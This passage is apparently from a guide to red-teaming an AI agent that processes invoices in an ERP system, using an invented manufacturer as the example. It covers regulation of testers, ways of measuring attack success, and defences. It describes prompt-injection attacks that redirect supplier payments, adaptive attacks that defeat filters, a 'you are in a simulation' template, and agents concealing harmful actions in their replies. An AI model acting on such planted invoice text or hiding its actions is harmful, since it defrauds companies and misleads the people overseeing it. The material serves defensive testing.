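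Oracle lists "prompt-injection testing" in a column headed "Relevant Oracle control areas and shared-responsibility considerations", which leaves it unclear whether Oracle does the testing or expects the customer to. Oracle also says that its examples of infrastructure controls are not "a universal product guarantee".

Microsoft publishes more about its methods than the other two vendors, but the five case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the products or give success rates. A Dynamics 365 customer can learn how Microsoft tests from them, but not how well the ERP agents withstood the tests. Customers of all three vendors still need answers to Calder's five questions.

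### Recruitment and the EU AI Act

The law can also limit a company's choice of testers, depending on its industry and what its agent does. The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk. In its brief on Joule Agents, SAP confirms that this affects agents in its human resources software, SuccessFactors, that screen and rank candidates, evaluate performance or allocate tasks. SAP had not finished assessing its other products in June 2026 and expected more to qualify as high-risk.

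The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces that article of the EU AI Act, requires protection against attacks such as poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead a model. A CV with hidden instructions for the model seems to be such an input. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of employment systems check their own compliance through an internal procedure, without a notified body, the independent assessor that the Act requires in some other cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the procedure, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation and check its design process.

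This procedure does not specify who should attack the system, what experience they need or whether they must be independent. Technical standards could fill the gap, but SAP did not expect them before the end of 2026. The Commission can also require outside assessment later. A company that buys a recruitment agent can ask its vendor for evidence, but one that builds its own will probably be the provider and have to produce the evidence itself.

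These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet include the changes, so a provider should check the amended law before relying on self-assessment. Applicants can already hide instructions in their CVs, so the delay is a poor reason to postpone testing.

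### Financial firms and DORA

Financial firms face much more detailed rules about testers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent, and the firm must prevent conflicts of interest. An ERP agent that releases a bank's payments could easily fall under this rule.

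Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. They must do this at least every three years, on live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who may take part:

| | Outside testers | Internal testers |
|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each | A test lead and at least two others, all employed by the firm or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months |
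| Evidence of quality | Five references, professional insurance, and certification or a code of conduct | A written policy on competence, training and conflicts of interest, and approval by the authority |
| Limits | None on how often the firm may use them | The firm must use outsiders for every third test, and major banks may not use internal testers at all |

A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so the arrangement that suits Calder would not satisfy the requirement for an outside test. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend the firm do not know about it because, according to the Commission, people who expect a test are more alert than usual and change its outcome.

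The regulation requires testers to understand the firm's business and to know how to deceive staff, but it doesn't mention language models, so a bank could hire a fully qualified team that had never attacked an agent. The outside specialists who research likely attackers also propose the scenarios, so the test may not involve the agent unless they consider it a target. The bank can include the agent when it defines the scope, and can check that the testers have experience attacking agents.

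DORA also provides a way to test despite vendors' restrictions. If a test could harm a vendor's other customers, the vendor and the bank may agree that the vendor will hire an outside tester for several financial firms together. A manufacturer could suggest a similar arrangement through a user group, but no comparable law supports the request.

### Controls over financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion. Brundage and colleagues recount that the Act, passed after the scandals at Enron and elsewhere, also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise these auditors.

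The Act does not require red teaming, and an audit can miss what a red team would find. Suppose an auditor examines 25 drafts of new bank details and sees that clerk A confirmed each one. The control operated every time, even if some of the drafts were forged. This sample would also omit any bank details that the agent saved directly. The auditor should instead sample from the change log of the supplier records, which includes changes made either way.

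A red team's report can give managers better evidence about a control, but the firm that audits the company's accounts is a poor choice to carry out the exercise. The auditor might recommend changes to the control and later have to judge whether they work. Brundage and colleagues note that US rules for financial auditors already separate audits from consulting for this reason.

### Who does what at Calder

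None of these laws determines who should perform Calder's exercises, because Calder makes pumps, has no US listing and does not use its agent for recruitment. It hires two outside testers for 16 days, one who knows language models and application security and one who knows ERP processes and authorisations. Calder's internal auditor works the remaining four days and contributes knowledge of fraud. All of these details are invented.

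| Task | Who does it | Who stays out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the threat modelling | The security employee who did not review the agent | The agent's developer, who could steer the discussion |
| Explain how invoices are really handled | Accounts-payable supervisor | Clerks A and B, because the red team will test them |
| Explain the agent's tools and roles | Developer and ERP administrator | Nobody |
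| Ask vendors for their test results | The same security employee | The integrator, which may earn money from the vendors' sales |
| Attack the agent and prepare the forged invoices | The two outside testers | The developer and the integrator, who would be attacking their own work |
| Devise the false cost for the year's accounts | Internal auditor | The accountant who reviews the figures, because the red team will test that review |
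| Watch the sessions and stop them if necessary | The other security employee | The testers, who should not supervise themselves |
| Test duplicate and split invoices | Accounts-payable supervisor | The outside testers, whose time costs more |
| Search scripts for the agent's password | ERP administrator, with a check by a security employee | Nobody |
| Correct factual errors in the draft report | Developer, administrator and supervisor | The integrator, unless the testers need to ask it about a setting |
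| Sign the report | The lead outside tester | Calder's managers, who may object in writing but not change the conclusions |
| Receive the report and decide what to do | Managing director | The manager who bought the agent, who may advise but not decide |

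## Running the attacks and measuring the results

The testers at Calder first find out what the agent does when nobody is attacking it. They then attack through each entry point separately, adapt the attacks that nearly work, combine the successful steps into a complete fraud and check whether anyone noticed. Calder and its results are invented.

### Recording normal behaviour

The testers run 90 ordinary invoices through the copy and write down which tools the agent calls, which records change and what its summaries contain. They add ten invoices that announce a genuine change of bank account, since an attacker will imitate these, and run each one 20 times to catch rare mistakes. In 196 of the 200 runs, the agent saves the new number as a draft for clerk A. In the other four, it does nothing. If it had sometimes saved a number straight into the live record, the testers could not later have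 attributed the same result to a hostile invoice.

The testers also use an authorised login to ask the agent directly to save a new number live, and it does. This confirms that the tool works in the copy. If it didn't, every attack would fail for a reason unrelated to security.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test environment of the same name that uses similar checks. It simulates office software, Slack messaging, travel booking and online banking. The researchers paired every ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases. AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can achieve it at all (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

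The banking setting accounts for 144 of the cases and is fairly close to ERP work. One of its tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of its attack goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. But it has no purchase orders, goods receipts or second approver, so a good score there would be weak evidence about Calder's controls.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures for each agent: the share of ordinary tasks it completes without an attack, the share of attack cases in which it still completes the task correctly, and the share in which the attacker reaches the goal. Calder needs all three, because an agent that ignored every invoice would have a perfect security score. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark used in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from outsiders. Calder's suppliers also send such instructions, such as requests for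 a reference number on the payment.

### Success means a change in the ERP system

The agent's account of its actions can be wrong. It may report that it updated a supplier's details when the ERP system rejected the request, or change an account number and leave that out of its summary. AgentDojo therefore measures success with ordinary code that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using another language model as the judge, because an attack that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

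Calder's testers write a similar check for each goal:

| Goal | Check after each attempt | How the check could miss a success |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a payment | Compare all supplier records with the saved version, then search the payment file for the testers' account number | Someone changes the number back before the comparison, so the testers also read the change log |
| Put a false cost into the year's accounts | Search the ledger at closing for the services the testers invented | A clerk books the cost under another description |
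| Export salaries | Search answers, files, logs and tool replies for €61,347.19, the invented employee's pay | The agent writes 61.347,19, "about 61,000" or the monthly figure of €5,112.27 |

A leak doesn't change any data in the ERP system, so the third check has to search text. It searches both tool replies and the model's answers, because a salary that reaches the model has also reached the model provider, even if no employee sees it.

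Some results need judgement, such as whether a summary would mislead clerk A. A language model can classify these, but a person should reread a sample to count how many successes the model missed and how many failures it marked as successes. After every attempt, the testers restore the copy to its saved state so that an account number left by one attempt isn't counted as a success in the next.

### Testing each entry point

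The testers send the same request through an emailed PDF, the body of an email, a field on the supplier portal and an employee's question. They change one thing at a time because small differences can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tried a standard attack on GPT-4o. It succeeded in about 46% of cases when it named neither the user nor the model. Naming both correctly raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. Injected text worked best near the end of a tool's reply, with success rates of up to 70%. A tester who puts the hostile sentence at the top of the invoice and gets the buyer's name wrong could conclude that the agent is much safer than it is.

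Much of this work is repetitive, and two free tools can automate parts of it. Garak, a scanner maintained by Nvidia, sends a model large sets of known attack prompts, searches the replies for signs of failure and reports the results for each type of attack. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a kit for building attacks. The tester connects a target, chooses how to transform each prompt, such as by translating or encoding it, and can have a second model rewrite failed attempts over several turns.

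| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Use at Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Known weaknesses in a model, and whether a new version has brought any back | A changed supplier record, unless someone writes a check for it | None in this exercise, because the scope excludes the model on its own |
| PyRIT | Variants of an attack that work after many others have failed | Fraud that breaks no technical rule | Generating and sending variants of a hostile invoice |
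| A person | False but plausible statements, gaps between departments, chains of small steps | Rare failures, because nobody has the patience for hundreds of repetitions | Finding the first version of each attack and completing the fraud |

Before either tool is useful here, someone has to write a connector that delivers each prompt as an invoice and link the tool to the checks on the ERP system.

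Replaying known attacks is also becoming less informative. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. These were jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its developer's rules, so the results carry over only partly to hostile invoices. Attacks that merely disguised the request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised the request after each reply. VentureBeat reports that the company Promptfoo found a similar gap in an older model, GPT-5.2, where jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations.

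People are still better at linking steps into an attack. Microsoft reports that its red team completed several attacks that began with outside content and ended in data theft or access to further systems, with no human action after someone started the agent. It warns that testing the model alone will not reveal such chains.

### Adapting the attacks

The best evidence for adapting attacks to the target comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It describes AgentDojo tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted prompt injection better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them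 on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings. An attacker could therefore develop a malicious invoice by testing it on a home-made agent that uses the same model as Calder's, without seeing Calder's prompt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the method still matters. If Calder's testers had stopped after the standard attacks, they would have reported a success rate of 11% against an agent that a determined attacker could mislead four times in five. Testing on held-back tasks is also worth copying. The testers develop their wording on invoices from five fictitious suppliers and test it on invoices from other suppliers, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of a few documents.

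#### Two public competitions

Competitions test models against many people adapting their attacks at once. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

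Direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised transaction, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own targets, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap is large, and Calder's agent receives nearly all of its text indirectly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern, with low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

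The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts most failed in nearly all of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, limited to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

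These rates are low partly because an attack had to meet two conditions in most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the second condition in roughly half of those. Nobody chats with Calder's agent while it processes invoices, so a thief would have less need for a deceptive reply, and the 16% figure is more relevant.

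Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on other models. They succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models after minor changes. Calder's testers should therefore start with attacks known to work on strong models.

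Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A stranger writing to Calder knows much less, though a dishonest employee might know nearly as much. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends that companies compare how well models resist attack before choosing one, because models differed sharply and the more capable ones were not always safer.

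### Figures from 2026

Newer models resist known attacks far better. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan had built from its competitions. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
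| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the best reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish and had some of its filters on when its own models were tested. Anthropic was unsure whether the other developers' models had comparable protection. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise reports that the model resists prompt injection much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

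In scenarios where agents call tools, as Calder's does, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% after 15 attempts. That result would only partly reassure Calder, even if it used the same model, because the benchmark replays attacks that people devised against other models. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which had trained on the test scenarios, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

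Even that result needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic's filters sent 95% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered succeeded, and all the successes were against Opus 4.8. Customers who buy one model may therefore have some of their invoices processed by another.

Both tests also measure resistance to instructions planted by an attacker. A forged invoice that only gives a new account number contains no such instruction. The agent is supposed to act on the number, so even a model that resists every planted instruction could still prepare a fraudulent change.

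### Six successes in 200 attempts

Calder's testers find that the emailed PDF is the most promising route. They write 25 versions of a hostile invoice and send each one eight times. In 6 of the 200 attempts, the agent saves the testers' account number to the live record without creating a draft for clerk A.

The attack success rate is 6/200, or 3%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different number, so the testers also report a range. For an observed rate p in n attempts, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives its ends as

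(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the range is about 1.4% to 6.4%.

An attacker who sends more than one invoice has a greater than 3% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had a 3% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Using the ends of the interval instead of 3% gives a range of 51% to 96%. Someone at Calder might notice 50 hostile invoices in a morning, but if they were spread over a month, they would make up only one in every 20 invoices.

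#### Why the attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but published success rates rise more slowly with repetition than this assumption predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack beat that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have brought it to practically 100%.

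This is because some attacks can work against the target and others never will, however often the attacker repeats them. Shade's results against Opus 5 are an extreme example. Only 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in almost every scenario within 200 attempts, but it did so in only 27 of the 40 and failed all 200 times in each of the other 13.

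The same thing happened at Calder. All six successes came from one version of the invoice, which presented the new account number as the correction of a typing error. It worked in six of its eight attempts, while the other 24 versions failed every time. An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on how they use their 50 attempts:

| Use of 50 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
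| Independent attempts at 3% each | 78% |
| One version picked at random and sent 50 times | 4% |
| All 25 versions sent twice each | 94% |

The last two rows assume that the successful version works 75% of the time and the others never work, which gives the same 3% average. An attacker who already knows which version works needs only one or two invoices.

The best of the 25 versions may have succeeded by luck, so the testers send it another 40 times and count only the new attempts. It succeeds 36 times, or 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. The report should lead with this figure. The overall success rate of 3% is accurate, but it mostly reflects how many bad ideas the testers tried first, and trying 25 more bad ideas would have halved it.

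The interval of 1.4% to 6.4% has the same problem, because it also assumes that the runs are independent. Eight runs of one invoice are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. To estimate what share of wordings would work, the testers have 25 observations and one success, which is compatible with a success rate from under 1% to about 20%.

#### No successes in 300 attempts

For the salary goal, the testers ask the agent 300 differently worded questions from logins without payroll access, and the invented employee's pay never appears. The true success rate could still be 1%, since at that rate all 300 attempts would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the rate could still be as high as 3/n.

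For the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, the rule gives a limit of about 0.8%. The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, so 300 versions of the same question would justify less confidence than 300 different approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

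Calder has better evidence in this case than the 300 failures. When the testers call the payroll report directly with the agent's account, the ERP system rejects the call because the report is no longer in the agent's role. That check is ordinary code, so a few attempts are enough to test it. The 300 questions are mainly a way to look for other routes to the same data.

### From a changed record to a payment

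To test whether a changed supplier record can lead to theft, the testers let one of the direct changes continue through the rest of the process. Clerk B compares the invoice with the order and the receipt, finds that they match and approves the payment. The file for the bank contains the testers' account number.

They then remove the agent's permission to save bank details directly, as the scope provides, and try the route through clerk A. Over three weeks, they mix 20 forged invoices with ordinary ones. Each forged invoice includes notice of a new bank account but no hidden instructions.

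| Stage | Forged invoices that reached it |
|---|---|
| Agent received the invoice | 20 |
| Agent saved a draft with the new account number | 18 |
| Clerk A confirmed the draft | 4 |
| Clerk B approved the payment | 3 |
| Payment file contained the testers' account number | 3 |

The success rate is 15%, with an interval of 5% to 36%. The interval is wide because people can judge only a limited number of invoices, but we can still make a decision, since even 5% would be unacceptable for a payment control.

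The stages also show where the fraud stopped. For the other 14 drafts, Clerk A emailed the supplier at the address printed on the invoice and waited for an answer. The testers had not prepared any replies, so these drafts were still pending, not rejected, when the exercise ended. A thief would have answered within the hour, so the true rate is probably well above 15%. The testers recommend repeating this part with replies.

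For the false cost, the internal auditor submits 20 invoices for services that nobody ordered. Ten of them state that a manager has approved the work. When the year closes in the copy, the ledger contains five of these ten and two of the other ten. A difference at least this large would arise by chance in about a third of such experiments, so Calder can't tell whether the claim of approval helped. Overall, seven of the 20 false costs got past the agent, the clerks and the accountant who reviewed the figures.

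### Whether anyone noticed

The testers record when each attack began, when anyone first became suspicious and whether that person could still have stopped the payment. At Calder, nobody reported any of the 20 forged invoices to the security staff. Clerk A thought three looked odd but did not know whom to tell. No automatic alert went off when the agent changed a live record, because it had permission to do so.

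To detect an attack spread over many small steps, a company needs software that examines the whole session. Most of the systems that Microsoft's red team tested had no such software. At Calder, a whole session would include the invoice, the change of account and the payment, but three separate systems record these events and nobody compares the records.

The testers also check whether Calder could work out afterwards what had happened. They give the logs from three successful attacks to the security employee who led the threat modelling and has not seen the invoices. In all three cases she finds the changed account number and the time of the change. She can trace only two of the changes back to an invoice, because someone had deleted the third email from the mailbox and the agent's platform had kept only a summary of it. In a real theft, Calder would have known that its agent had changed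 the number but not why.

### What a finding must record

A developer who receives a finding will usually try to reproduce it, but one failed attempt proves little. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks from their competition, and many failed the second time, even against the model they had first worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, one retry will fail half the time, but five retries will all fail only about 3% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest averaging over several sessions.

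A finding should therefore contain enough detail to recreate the conditions. The table shows the record for Calder's most serious one.

| Item | Calder's entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and any substitute model that answered | The provider replaces the model and the attack appears to be fixed |
| Prompts | Full text of the agent's standing instructions, with the date | A developer tests against a newer prompt |
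| Tool descriptions | Saved copies, including that of the tool that updates supplier records | Another company changes a description and with it the agent's behaviour |
| Roles | The agent's ERP role and every permission in it | The attack fails on a test account with fewer permissions |
| Hostile document | The original PDF, stored with restricted access | A retyped version loses hidden text or changes its position |
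| Starting state | Saved version of the copy, with the supplier's old account number | The agent reacts differently because the record has already changed |
| Runs | 36 successes in 40 new attempts; 6 in 200 across all 25 versions | Nobody can tell a reliable attack from a lucky one |
| Success check | The program that compares the supplier records | Two testers count different things |
| Logs | Tool calls, ERP change log, approvals and times | Calder can't show which control failed |

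Settings are easy to get wrong. Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan mislabelled some results in earlier system cards. The model could reason before answering in runs marked "without thinking", because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly. Calder's testers can avoid this by saving both the settings they request and the settings listed in the provider's reply.

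A count of successful attacks needs an explicit denominator. The 2025 competition's published overall success rate was 12.7% per user session, but its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of 3.4% per attempt. Both figures may be correct, since a session could probably include several attempts. A manager who compared Calder's 3% with a rate that uses a different denominator would draw the wrong conclusion.

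Each finding records the business result and how far the attack got. Calder's entry reads: "An emailed invoice can replace a supplier's bank account without a clerk's confirmation. In one complete run, the payment file contained the new account and nobody noticed."

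## Fixing, retesting and accepting the remaining risk

It is better to fix this finding in ordinary code than in the agent's prompt. Calder's developer could add a firmer instruction to the prompt within the hour, and the testers' success rate would probably fall, but the agent's account could still change any supplier's bank details. Tracing the attack from the invoice to the payment file would show the earliest step at which code could block it, and that check would work the same way even if an invoice had misled the model.

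### The order of fixes

The table puts the fixes that still work after the model has been deceived at the top.

| Fix | How it works | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or permission | The ERP system refuses the request | A person has to do the task | Another role or tool allows the same action |
| Fixed check in the ERP system | Code matches the invoice to the order, or blocks a new account until someone has phoned the supplier | Phone calls and later payments | A false invoice satisfies the rule, or a thief changed the phone number first |
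| Limits on parameters and outbound data | Software between the model and its tools rejects values or destinations that are not allowed | Somebody has to maintain the limits | A permitted value is false, or a permitted channel carries the data out |
| Review of changed tool descriptions | The agent cannot use a changed tool until someone approves the new text | The agent's work waits for the reviewer | The description stays the same and the tool's output turns hostile |
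| Human approval | A person confirms each action | Minutes per case | The approver is tired or sees only the attacker's evidence |
| Input filter | A classifier or second model looks for instructions in documents | Fees, and genuine documents blocked by mistake | Reworded attacks, and lies that contain no instruction |
| Wording in the system prompt | The developer tells the model to treat documents as data | Almost nothing | The model does not follow it |

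The last two fixes depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an objection to this from the cloud provider AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation: "The model is never the control." They recommend applying the user's permissions when software fetches the data, before any of it enters the prompt, so that the agent never receives, and can't leak, a salary the user isn't allowed to see.

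Parameter limits are useful when an agent needs a tool but not everything the tool can do. Calder could let its agent propose payments only to the account already in the supplier record. SAP sells a gateway that checks the contents of each call in this way. Limits on outbound data are harder to get right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a misled model can put confidential data into a plausible message.

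Microsoft advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt, and to switch on only the tools an agent needs. Calder can store a copy of every description and have software suspend any tool whose description no longer matches the copy. If the tool's maker changes the wording every week, though, the reviewer may soon approve the changes without reading them.

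Approval is weaker still when the agent decides whether to ask for it. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a test scenario close to Calder's, in which a note in an invoice is meant to redirect a payment. The assistant asks the user to confirm payments because of an instruction in its system prompt. That kind of confirmation belongs in the bottom row of the table. If the ERP system blocks payments that have no recorded approval, the approval step is a fixed check, although the approver can still be wrong.

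### Filters and prompts against attackers who adapt

There is strong evidence against relying on the bottom two rows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, measured with fixed or weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

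Two of the defences relied on wording. One marked which text the model should trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside text. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks got past them, but more than 95% of the adapted ones did. Three of the four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, but a stranger emailing Calder could not, so these rates are close to a worst case.

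*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who had six rounds to revise the attacks and learned only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. The figure was 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having less information hampers the attacker, but 28% is still far too high for a payment system.

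PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut agents' completion rate on normal tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. If a filter did the same at Calder, people would have to handle at least 3,000 invoices a year.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when more of the agent's task depends on the document. With no defence, 87.5% of attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded when the document determined what to do, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precisely specified kinds of task. Calder's standing request amounts to "deal with whatever is in the mailbox". Narrowing it to "record the invoice number, date and amount" would by itself improve security.

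Later results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the attack between them, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%. The most resistant agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, did much better against attempts to change stored data, which is the case closest to Calder's. Only 7.90% of those attacks succeeded.

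*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that stricter prompt instructions were the most effective single defence it tried, though their effect on usefulness varied between models. Its attacks came from 56 prepared scenarios, so this result doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers rewrote their text to defeat the prompt's wording. Calder should write the stricter prompt, since it takes little effort, but assume that a patient attacker will get past it.

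Moving to a newer model also reduces the risk, but does not remove it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to attack models from Google and other developers in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three slightly older Gemini models did so in between one and ten scenarios, and three open-weight models in one each. Google's additional defences outside the model were switched off, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the task. A model might refuse an obviously criminal action, but a change of account number looks as routine as these goals did.

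### Designs that separate instructions from data

Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes be deceived and design the agent to limit the resulting harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns and reason through how to apply them to ten example systems, but do not test them experimentally.

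One of their examples is an agent that searches files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In the safer design, a separate model without tools reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can at worst be wrongly counted as one. Calder could likewise have an isolated model return an invoice number, a date and an amount in a fixed format, so that no free text reaches the model that calls the ERP system. This would make the agent somewhat less useful. For example, it could no longer act on a supplier's written request for a particular payment reference.

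CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others, uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent may call and in what order. The second reads the documents but has no tools. Text in an invoice therefore can't add a step to the program, though it can still supply a value that a step uses. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can refuse a tool call on that basis.

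A plan written in advance works poorly when something unexpected happens. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite CaMeL's own results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.

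*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in multi-agent systems, where task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. In a separate security test, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed hostile text to another in a request. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero but lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points. The attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

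Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such tools, tested it with a small open model and found that the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, but the researchers warn that it was the only one they tried and may have been weak. With Progent, the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

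None of these designs alone would stop the forged invoices that fooled Calder's clerks. The invoices contained a false account number but no instruction, and CaMeL lets a document supply values. Calder would have to add a policy that an account number from an email may never enter a supplier record. An administrator can get the same protection by removing the agent's permission to enter account numbers in supplier records.

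### One finding, from result to retest

All the figures in this example are invented. On the day the testers report that the agent can save bank details directly, Calder removes that permission. A hostile invoice can still make the agent draft a change for clerk A, so the managers consider adding an input filter or an ERP rule that bars the agent from drafting such changes.

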